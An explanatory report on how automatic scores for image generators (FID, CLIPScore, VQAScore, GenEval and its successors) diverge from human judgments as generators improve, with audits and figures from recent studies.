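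The same researchers then tried to lower the score without improving the pictures. They used StyleGAN2, a strong GAN, trained separately on five collections of images. First they discarded generated images until Inception-v3 assigned the rest to ImageNet classes in the same proportions as the real ones, which cut FID by 8 to 11%. Then they generated 250,000 images, adjusted each image's chance of selection to minimise FID, and drew 50,000. The generator stayed the same, but FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for places.

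Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the images, although a fall of that size would normally count as a breakthrough. They relied on their own judgment rather than outside raters, but they also recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and it fell by only 4 to 11%. Most of the gain therefore came from matching the proportions of seat belts and bow ties.

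This can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose training relied on an ImageNet classifier, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces, but its faces were more distorted. An earlier human study had also found them worse.

### Diffusion models marked down

By 2023 many of the best generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested whether FID scored these models fairly. They took 41 generators trained on four image collections and paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether individual pictures were real or generated. They used the 207,000 responses to calculate a human error rate for each generator, which is higher when its pictures are harder to tell from real ones.

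Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three of the collections and tied with GANs on the fourth, which consisted of faces, but FID often ranked them below GANs. On the three higher-resolution collections, none of the common scores computed from Inception features correlated strongly with people's judgements. One of those collections was ImageNet, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain the lack of strong correlation.

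Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class, because FID could still have been right if the diffusion models produced less varied pictures, which people judging one image at a time would not notice. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety of real images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. They also checked that people were not simply calling unusual images fake, and found no evidence that the best models on the larger datasets did well by copying training images.

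They kept the formula and replaced the network with DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied set of images without class labels. This mostly removed the disagreement with people. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more classes than Inception-v3, had much the same tendency to focus on a single object, so the problem with Inception-v3 is more its training to name objects than its age. The study's main weakness is that each collection had only 8 to 13 generators to correlate, a problem also found in machine translation.

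### The Gaussian assumption and the number of images

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) questioned the formula as well as the network. The formula assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak, but a classifier that separates 1,000 classes should produce features in many clusters. They applied three standard statistical tests to the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three firmly rejected the Gaussian assumption.

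The consequences can be as bad as those in the third row of the table above. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes a set of artificial features in two clusters, built to have the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real images. With 25,000 samples, the FID between the artificial and real features was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real features.

The covariance matrix also has about 4 million entries, and estimating it from too few images inflates the score. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable figure. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) scored random samples of real ImageNet training images against the full training set, as if a perfect generator had made them. A sample of 10,000 scored 4.13, one of 30,000 scored 1.37 and one of 50,000 scored 0.85. A diffusion model called DiT scored 1.92 on 100,000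 images, so a perfect generator tested on only 10,000 could look worse than DiT. Using the same number of images for every generator does not fully solve this, because the size of the bias depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 (recounted in *TRIG*, 2026).

Jayasumana and colleagues also compared FID with human preference. They ran a text-to-image model called Muse normally and again with some of its refinement steps cut. Raters saw pairs of images made from the same 1,633 prompts and preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases and the shortened one in 6.9%. The shortened version nevertheless had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better). Part of this disagreement may arise because FID measures resemblance to COCO photographs, while the raters chose the picture that looked better. That would not easily explain why FID also improved, to 18.02, when the researchers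 deliberately corrupted a fifth of the codes from which the full version's pictures were built, which visibly damaged them.

### Network errors and statistical errors

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) helps to separate the two sources of error because it uses the same Inception features without assuming a Gaussian. KID also gave the shortened Muse a better score, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection of images distorted KID as much as it distorted FID. In Stein and colleagues' data, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators almost identically when they used the same features. Changing the network that produced the features altered the ranking and brought it closer to human rankings.

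The network is therefore the more likely cause of the three failures that involve real generators: FID rewards matching ImageNet classes, rates diffusion models poorly, and favors the shortened Muse. KID is an imperfect control because its usual form compares only a few more properties of the features than FID does, but the evidence from changing the network supports the same conclusion.

Three of FID's flaws come from its formula, so a better network would not fix them. The formula can give a perfect score to a distribution shaped differently from the real one, it inflates scores in small samples, and it merges realism and variety into one number. *CADMA* (2026) points out that when one model beats another on FID, nobody can tell whether realism or variety made the difference.

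Researchers disagree about how much the statistical errors matter. Stein and colleagues consider the Fréchet distance a strong grader once it has suitable features. Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both the features and the distance. Their metric, CMMD, combines CLIP features with a distance that doesn't assume the features follow a particular distribution. Vashist and colleagues argue that switching to DINOv2 features is not enough, and cite pairs of generators that the Fréchet distance still ranks wrongly. But they judged those rankings against a distance they devised themselves, without human labels, so the case against the Inception network is better supported than the case against the Fréchet distance.

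### Scores better than those of real photographs

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, all real, get an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training images. Many recent generators get a better score, 1.5 or less. But in a human preference study, people chose the real photographs over the best generator's images more than half the time.

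The validation photographs' score of 1.68 is a slightly easy target. Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 training images, which suggests that the validation photographs differ a little from the training set and that a generator that imitated the training set perfectly would score lower than they do. Yang and colleagues reached 0.72, below both figures, by training generators directly on FID. But the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures, so at this level a lower score no longer means a more realistic image.

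### Who still reports FID, and why

FID is still standard. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) calls it "ubiquitously used", and *CADMA* calls it the dominant benchmark in image generation. Vashist and colleagues agree that it is the most widely used, though they consider it "too saturated to be a reliable benchmark". These are impressions from people in the field, which are weaker evidence than the paper counts that document BLEU's dominance.

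Researchers working on general image generators mainly use FID to compare a new method with earlier ones. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) uses FID and KID in its main comparison and repeats the comparison with DINOv2 features and CMMD in an appendix. It notes that scores based on Inception features can differ from human judgments of modern generators.

Specialists use FID to check whether synthetic pictures look real, often on subjects that ImageNet hardly covers. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) applies it to images of rubbish on the seabed. *M3-Score* (2026) describes it as the most frequently reported score for synthetic medical images, despite the mismatch between those images and the network's training data. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026)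 uses no other quantitative score, but for comparison it gives the FID between two batches of real scans of the same kind and between healthy and diseased scans. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) reports FID for textures but warns that it is a poor measure outside ImageNet's categories.

The usual defence of FID is practical. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) acknowledges the known faults but values FID and similar scores as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are not feasible. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add that very high values reliably indicate failed training, that FID tracks the progress of a training run well, and that improvements from tuning one system's settings generally appear to be real. They advise caution when comparing systems that differ in design or training.

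Vashist and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet fit this advice. The table below shows IMM, a generator that can make a picture in one to eight steps. More steps should give better pictures.

| Generator | FID | Same formula with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 |
| IMM, 2 steps | 3.67 | 230 |
| IMM, 4 steps | 2.19 | 163 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 |
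| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 |

Within IMM, both columns give the same order. Among the last three generators, which come from different families, the two orders are opposite. Similarity between generators does not guarantee a correct ranking, though, because the two versions of Muse were the same model and FID still gave the worse one a better score.

FID is also credited with detecting lost variety. The formula does this, but less dependably with Inception features than with DINOv2 features. Stein and colleagues ran DiT with a setting that makes its pictures more convincing but more alike. People mistook more of them for real, while the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features correctly reflected the loss of variety. Vashist and colleagues show that one-step IMM produces visibly more varied pictures than BigGAN, an older GAN, yet BigGAN has the better Inception-based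 FID, 6.67 against 8.11.

### Dating the lag

Researchers began using FID in 2017. The first evidence of failure came in 2020 and 2021, when several groups, according to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, reported that people and FID ranked generators differently on images unlike ImageNet. In 2023, Stein and colleagues found the same disagreement on ImageNet itself. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) described FID's inconsistency with human perception as already known, although 17 of the 37 papers it surveyed had relied on automatic scores alone. Specialists therefore took about three years to recognize the problem, and FID had still not been replaced by November 2026, some six years after the first reports.

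The true starting point may be earlier than 2020, since Inception-v3 was no better suited to faces in 2017 than it is now. The gap between generators has narrowed since then. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could shift the FID of a set of faces by about 3.5 points without visibly improving the images. An error of that size would not have reversed the 9-point difference that Heusel and colleagues found on another face dataset, but it is many times the 0.24-point difference between Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2.

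## CLIPScore: one network's similarity score for captions and generated images

Many researchers use CLIPScore to check whether a generated picture matches its prompt, which FID does not measure. It comes from image captioning, in which a program describes a photograph in a sentence. Captioning researchers had already seen overlap scores fail much as BLEU did.

### Machine captions that outscored human ones

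In 2015 the organisers of a captioning competition on COCO photographs ranked the teams by CIDEr. Like BLEU, CIDEr counts runs of words that a caption shares with human captions, but gives more weight to rarer runs. People then judged the 15 most promising entries alongside human-written captions. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report in *Show and Tell* that their own entry, from Google, had the best CIDEr score and tied for first place among the machines in the human judging.

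| Captions | CIDEr | BLEU | Judged at least as good as a human caption | Passed as human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's entry | 0.943 | 0.309 | 27.3% | 31.7% |
| Human | 0.854 | 0.217 | 63.8% | 67.5% |

CIDEr ranked the human captions eighth, although people clearly preferred them. Across 12 of the competing systems, CIDEr scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. With so few systems, that could easily be chance (p = 0.13), according to *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018).

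The machines scored well partly because they wrote stock captions, which match the references because they contain what most people would write. An early version of Google's system produced a sentence already in its training data 80% of the time, and the competition version still did so 60% of the time. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a broken fire hydrant. The machine caption "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street" has a CIDEr score of 205. A human caption that also mentioned that the hydrant was "busted" and that the water made a rainbow scored 121.

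The COCO leaderboard kept ranking systems by CIDEr. By 2021 the human captions were in 250th place, and some researchers were claiming superhuman captioning.

### How CLIPScore works

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. In the version CLIPScore uses, each network turns its input into a list of 512 numbers. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its caption's list and in a different direction from other captions' lists. Because the lists share one space, a program can compare pictures and texts directly.

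Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, kept CLIP's weights fixed and used it as a grader:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

Here **c** is the caption's list of numbers and **v** is the picture's. To get the cosine, one scales both lists to length 1, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1.

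Suppose each list had only three numbers and the picture's was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A good caption at (0, 0.4, 0.92) would have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a score of 0.80. A poor caption at (0.2, 0.1, 0.97) would have a cosine of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 and a score of 0.50. Some researchers multiply the cosine by 100 instead, which would make these scores 32 and 20.

CLIPScore needs no reference captions, so it doesn't penalize a caption for mentioning a detail, such as a rainbow, that other people left out. On one set of photographs with expert ratings, CLIPScore's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.31 for BLEU, which both use references. It did much worse on news photographs, where a good caption names people and occasions that can't be identified from the picture alone. On those photographs, it matched people's choice between two captions 65% of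 the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older overlap score.

### Human captions under the new score

Kasai and colleagues tested whether CLIPScore had fixed the problem from 2015. For each of 500 COCO photographs, they took one human caption and captions from four strong systems. Four of the researchers scored each caption from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for coverage of what mattered in the picture, without knowing which system had written it. A caption's total score was the average of the two, minus small penalties for faults such as bad grammar.

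| Captions | People's total | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

CIDEr gave the human captions the same score as the weakest system. CLIPScore ranked all five in the right order but still underrated the human captions. In people's ratings, the gap was 0.31 between the human captions and VinVL-large, but only 0.04 between VinVL-large and VinVL-base. In CLIPScore, the two gaps were nearly the same, at 0.007 and 0.005.

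CLIPScore improved mainly on coverage. For single captions, its correlation with people's coverage scores was 0.28, compared with 0.11 for CIDEr. Its correlation with their accuracy scores was slightly lower than CIDEr's, at 0.17 compared with 0.21. Kasai and colleagues criticised the practice of keeping graders fixed and concluded that researchers should update them regularly as models become stronger.

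### The move to generated images

CLIPScore uses the same formula whether a machine wrote the caption or made the picture, so it could grade text-to-image models without changes. By 2024, developers were reporting it for most new text-to-image systems, according to *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). But Hessel and colleagues had validated it on captions for existing pictures, mostly photographs. They had not tested whether it could distinguish generated images that followed their prompts from those that did not.

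Lin and colleagues ran that test with a larger version of CLIP on sets of generated images that people had marked as matching or not matching their prompts. On a set called DrawBench, a matching image outscored a non-matching one 49% of the time, no better than chance. On images made from COCO captions, the figure was 64%.

### Who does what to whom, and how many

One reason for these results is that CLIP reduces a whole sentence to one list of numbers before comparing it with anything. The list records fairly well which things the sentence mentions. Hessel and colleagues tested correct captions against versions with one noun changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore gave the correct one the higher score 87% of the time. The list is much worse at recording how the things relate. Lin and colleagues note that CLIP tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass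 is eating the horse".

CLIP's training probably encouraged this. The network had to pick a picture's own caption from among the captions of other pictures. Those captions usually mentioned different things, so the network rarely needed word order to recognise the right one.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test of word order. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores every picture with every caption. It passes the text test if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own picture. To pass the group test, it must pass both. Lin and colleagues give these results for the larger CLIP:

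| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The image test is the closest to grading a text-to-image model, and CLIP did worse on it than random scores would. This would be expected if CLIP gives the two captions nearly identical lists of numbers, because the picture that scores higher with one caption will then score higher with the other too, which counts as a failure. CLIP also did poorly on items that involve counting, such as "three white and two brown eggs", passing the group test on 7.8% of them.

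Winoground is harder than a pure test of word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. At least two-thirds of the items have neither problem, so the items that do cannot account for most of CLIP's failures. On items that Lin and colleagues classed as needing only basic skills, CLIP's group score was still 9.9%.

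Thrush and colleagues tested twelve models, several of which process the picture and the text together instead of first reducing each to a single list. None did much better than chance, so the single list is only part of the explanation. A grader also needs training that makes relations between things matter.

### Long prompts and poor pictures

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software usually cuts off the rest, so only the first 50 to 70 words of a prompt affect the score. This didn't matter for COCO captions, which are about ten words long. But a generator that ignores the last third of a 100-word prompt may score no lower for it.

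CLIPScore is also a poor measure of image quality. A blurred photograph of a dog still matches the caption "a dog", so little in CLIP's training would lead it to score blurred images lower. The standard version also shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, which is under 5% of the pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. This removes much of the detail, which may include a deformed hand in the background.

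Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tested this by blending random noise into pictures from Imagic, an image editor. Standard CLIP gave noisier versions higher scores until noise made up 0.45 of the blend. (The paper's formula would make 0.45 the picture's share, but its description of the result only makes sense if 0.45 is the noise's share.) Indifference to quality would explain scores that stayed flat, but not scores that rose with noise, and the cause of the rise is unclear. Even images of pure noise got substantial scores. Their average cosine with the text was 0.20, compared with 0.30 for Imagic's finished pictures, which is 0.51 against 0.76 on CLIPScore's original scale.

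Researchers often report FID alongside CLIPScore to cover image quality, but FID also has problems with modern generators. Neither score shows what is wrong with a particular image. *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2023) kept CLIPScore for faces but replaced it for street scenes, partly for this reason and partly because CLIP performs poorly on images unlike its training data. The replacement was a network that labels every pixel, used to check whether each object in the prompt, such as a bicycle or a traffic light, appeared in the image.

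### VQAScore: asking whether the picture shows the text

Lin and colleagues proposed a replacement called VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model trained to answer questions about pictures. VQAScore puts the prompt into a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows "the moon is over the cow". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

This lets a language model process the prompt and the picture together, so it can check whether one object is above another. Lin and colleagues' best version still uses CLIP's picture network, but it passes on separate lists of numbers for different parts of the picture instead of one list for the whole. CLIP's picture network must therefore capture much of the information that CLIPScore misses, and CLIPScore loses it by compressing the picture and the text into one list each.

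| Test | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group test | 7.8% | 46.0% |
| DrawBench, matching image scored higher | 49.1% | 85.3% |
| COCO prompts, matching image scored higher | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic, agreement with people's choice of image | 76.0% | 84.0% |

VQAScore's Winoground group scores were 28.5% and 29.8% with two existing models instead of the one Lin and colleagues trained. The method therefore helped without a specially trained model, although the training raised the score a good deal.

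Earlier methods had split a prompt into several small questions and counted the right answers. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one of them generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", but the answer doesn't show whether the angry person is the one on the phone. This method scored 9.8% with the same vision-language model that gave VQAScore its 46.0%.

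VQAScore still performs far below the 85.5% that people reach on Winoground. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether a picture is attractive or free of bias. Like other fixed graders, it can also drift.

### Who still reports CLIPScore, and why

Many recent papers use CLIPScore, though there are no counts of its use to compare with those for BLEU. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, call it widely used and use it to choose an image generator for each prompt. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, report it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, two much stronger generators than those of 2021. In captioning, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the scores for descriptions of traffic scenes. Other researchers are trying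 to extend or repair it. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) assesses it on captions in several languages, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates to its scores.

Convenience probably explains much of CLIPScore's continued use. It needs no references, and in 2021 it could process about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Its image network has 86 million parameters, while the best version of VQAScore uses a language model with 11 billion. Researchers use different versions of CLIP and different scales, so comparability with older results is a weaker reason than it seems.

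Reported differences in CLIPScore are often small. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5 produce a picture in eight steps instead of 32. Their method scored 33.91 and the other 33.81, on the scale that multiplies the cosine by 100. CLIPScore performs at chance on some sets of generated images, so a difference of 0.1 can't show which method is better.

### The case for coarse use

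The same experiment also partly supports CLIPScore. As Cai and colleagues cut the number of steps from 32 to eight, four and three, the score fell from 34.97 to 33.91, 33.40 and 32.46. Fewer steps should make a generator worse, so CLIPScore ranked the versions of this one model as expected.

In Hessel and colleagues' original tests, CLIPScore scored a correct human caption above a human caption that was wrong for the picture 99.3% of the time. When both captions were correct and people had merely preferred one, it gave the preferred one the higher score 56.5% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. CLIPScore is therefore well suited to filtering a large collection of captioned pictures, where the aim is to discard pairs in which the text has nothing to do with the image.

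CLIPScore was better suited to comparing text-to-image models when the models often left out the main object. Lin and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 generators improved a great deal on basic prompts, but less on prompts that involve counting, comparison or logic, so a larger share of the remaining errors are the kinds CLIP detects worst. GenEval uses CLIP for a narrower task, identifying the colour of an object that a detector has already found.

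## GenEval: an object detector scoring newer image generators

CLIPScore gives a single number for how well a picture matches its whole prompt. GenEval, published in October 2023, separately checks each thing a prompt specifies, so it can also show which of them the picture got wrong. Developers adopted it widely, and Kamath and colleagues list eleven prominent papers that use it as a main test, including those on Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image.

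### How GenEval marks a picture

The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories. Its designers made them by filling templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions.

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a dining table |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of two backpacks |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a white teddy bear |
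| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave |

The objects in GenEval's prompts are the 80 kinds labeled in COCO, because most of the best detectors were trained on COCO photographs. The generator makes four pictures for each prompt. A detector, Mask2Former, then outlines and names every object it finds, giving each a confidence score between 0 and 1. GenEval normally keeps detections above 0.3, but for counting prompts it keeps only those above 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many objects.

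Single-object and two-object prompts need no further check. For counting, the number of detections must match the prompt. For colours, the software cuts out the object, paints its background grey and uses CLIP to pick the best match from ten colours. For positions, it compares the centres of the objects' bounding boxes, the rectangles that enclose them. One object counts as below another only if its centre is lower by more than a tenth of the two boxes' combined height.

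A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The generator's score is the average of its pass rates in the six categories.

### Correct pictures that fail

Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box is 100 units high, including the legs, and a suitcase 70 units high stands beneath it on the same floor. Their centres are 50 and 35 units above the floor, so they are 15 apart. The rule requires more than 17, so the picture fails. A suitcase 50 units high would pass, because the centres would be 25 apart and the rule would require more than 15.

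The detector also makes mistakes. For the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew a toothbrush in the air over a bus, and the detector labelled it a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms or people's hands, and birds in the sky. *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that GenEval also often fails correct pictures of a green hot dog, and attributes this to the weak association between hot dogs and the colour green.

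The GenEval paper had already identified some weaknesses in 2023. Background visible through holes in an object confused the colour check, overlapping objects of the same kind could merge into one box, and the detector performed poorly on clip art. The paper anticipated that users would replace the detector and the colour classifier as better ones appeared.

### Agreement with people in 2023

The designers collected five people's answers on each of 1,200 images. A third came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from a web search for existing pictures, and a third from IF-XL, the best generator they tested. GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five people gave the same verdict, GenEval matched it 91% of the time. CLIPScore matched people on 80% of all the images and 87% of the unanimous ones, even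 with a pass mark tuned separately for each category.

In the same study, GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 50 and IF-XL 61, while people gave them 57 and 72, an early sign of later trouble. Part of this difference may come from the choice of prompts, since people judged pictures for only 100 prompts per generator. The error didn't change the ranking, because IF-XL was far ahead on both measures.

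### The audit of December 2025

Kamath and colleagues tested eight generators from 2022 to 2025, taking one picture per prompt from each. They took a second set, using rewritten prompts, from the six generators whose training had included such prompts. A language model rewrote each short prompt as a detailed description, but the grader and the human judges still compared the picture with the original prompt. Three people judged each of the 7,742 pictures, and all three agreed on 85.1% of them.

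| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
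| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores for the two oldest generators were within about 3 points of human scores, but its score for Gemini was 17.7 points too low. It also scored Bagel above Gemini, 78.8 to 75.4, while people scored Gemini higher, 93.1 to 87.7. With 553 pictures from each generator, that 5.4-point gap in the human scores is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

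On rewritten prompts, GenEval ranked five of the six pairs among the last four generators in the table in the opposite order from people. This is weaker evidence, because people's scores for the four differ by only 1.9 points, too little to establish the true order from 553 pictures.

Papers usually reported improvements of 2 or 3 points over the previous best generator. GenEval underestimated Gemini by almost 9 points more than it underestimated Bagel, so its error in comparing two generators could be several times the reported improvement. Changing the random seed also moved a generator's score by 1 or 2 points. A reported gain of 2 points was therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the new generator was better.

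The errors also hid how little the generators had left to improve. With rewritten prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the pictures from each of the last four generators, but GenEval's scores of 80 to 87 suggested that the generators still failed about one prompt in six.

### Whether the detector became less accurate

An automatic benchmark needs prompts that are hard for generators but produce pictures its grader can judge easily. Kamath and colleagues argue that a benchmark can meet both conditions when it is new, then stop meeting the second as generators change. They attribute GenEval's benchmark drift to generated pictures looking less and less like COCO photographs, as in the dining table and toothbrush examples.

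Much of the widening gap would have appeared even if the detector's accuracy had stayed the same. Suppose GenEval misjudges 17% of correct pictures and 17% of incorrect ones, which matches its overall error rate in 2023. If a generator gets half its pictures right, the wrongful passes and wrongful failures cancel out, and its score is accurate. A perfect generator produces no incorrect pictures for GenEval to pass by mistake, so nothing offsets the wrongful failures, and it scores 83 instead of 100.

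This calculation predicts scores of 45 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 78 for Gemini, and the actual scores were 44.8 and 75.4. On the original prompts, its predictions are within 4 points of the actual scores for all eight generators. On rewritten prompts, GenEval's scores were closer to people's scores than the calculation predicts for five of the six generators. The average scores therefore do not show that the detector's error rate rose.

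To reverse the ranking, however, GenEval must have made mistakes at different rates on Bagel's and Gemini's pictures, because a constant error rate would bring all the scores closer together but leave them in the same order. It failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures. Unfamiliar-looking pictures are a plausible reason for the difference. Comparing GenEval's verdicts with people's on each generator's individual pictures would show how much of the gap this unfamiliarity accounts for.

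### Sixteen months unnoticed

Flux.1-dev came out in August 2024, sixteen months before the audit. Given rewritten versions of GenEval's prompts, it produced images that people judged correct for 95.3% of them, so a generator that could saturate the benchmark existed as soon as Flux.1-dev was released. The rewritten prompts came from Bagel's code repository, which dates from 2025, so nobody could have obtained this exact result in 2024.

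The results on the original prompts point to the same date without that complication. GenEval scored Flux.1-dev 10 points lower than people did, and Stable Diffusion 3 medium, from the same summer, 5 points lower. People's scores for the two models were only 2 points apart, so GenEval's 5-point error in comparing them was already larger than the difference it had to measure. This may have happened earlier, since the audit includes no generator between SDXL, from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 3 medium.

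*Echo-4o* pointed out the faulty verdicts in August 2025, four months before the audit. It treated scores between 0.8 and 0.9 as a sign of saturation and proposed GenEval++, a set of 280 harder prompts with the language model GPT-4.1 as the judge. The audit supplied the human labels needed to measure the problem.

Some developers have since given GenEval less weight. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator, gives GenEval scores only "for historical continuity". Six of the 14 generators in its table are tied at 0.84. One version of Boogu's model scored 0.92, while the version its developers consider stronger and chose to release scored 0.85.

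The report also argues that GenEval no longer matches people's preferences. It describes GPT-Image-2, the public's favourite, as ranking in the middle on GenEval, although its table puts the model second. Public votes also reward attractive pictures, which GenEval was not designed to measure, so a mismatch with those votes is weaker evidence against GenEval than the audit is. Boogu's developers nevertheless used GenEval to choose their text encoder, the part of the generator that reads the prompt.

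Other papers still rely on GenEval. *RAISE* (2026), which describes a method for refining pictures in repeated rounds, reports a record score of 0.94 and repeats the claim that the benchmark has "strong human correlation". The audit recorded no score that high, even for pictures that people passed 97% of the time. Some of the increase could come from making pictures easier for the detector to recognise.

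### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues published a replacement, GenEval 2, alongside their audit. It has 800 prompts, each made up of three to ten "atoms" (single objects, attributes, numbers or relations). One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Half of the benchmark's 40 object types are not in COCO. People judged that the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

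The new grader, Soft-TIFA, sends one question for each atom of the prompt to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the seven questions include how many bicycles there are and whether the cows are plastic. One picture by Flux.1-dev had the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the two correct numbers probabilities near zero and the other five correct answers 0.99 each.

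Soft-TIFA combines these probabilities in two ways. The ordinary average, 0.71 in this example, estimates the share of atoms the image gets right. The geometric mean multiplies the seven probabilities and takes the seventh root, which gives 0.01. It is meant to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt, since one very low probability lowers it sharply.

To test the grader, Kamath and colleagues calculated how often a picture that people marked correct gets a higher score than one they marked incorrect. Random guessing would get 50% on this measure, called AUROC. The geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%. VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same model.

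Soft-TIFA's scores are less accurate as estimates of how many prompts a generator gets right:

| Generator, original prompts | People, whole prompt right | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The formula partly explains the excess. If nine atoms have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.79, although the picture is probably wrong. As with GenEval, the error is largest for Gemini, but this time the score is too high. Soft-TIFA orders the eight generators much better, agreeing with people on 26 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other two pairs, people's scores differ by less than 1.5 points.

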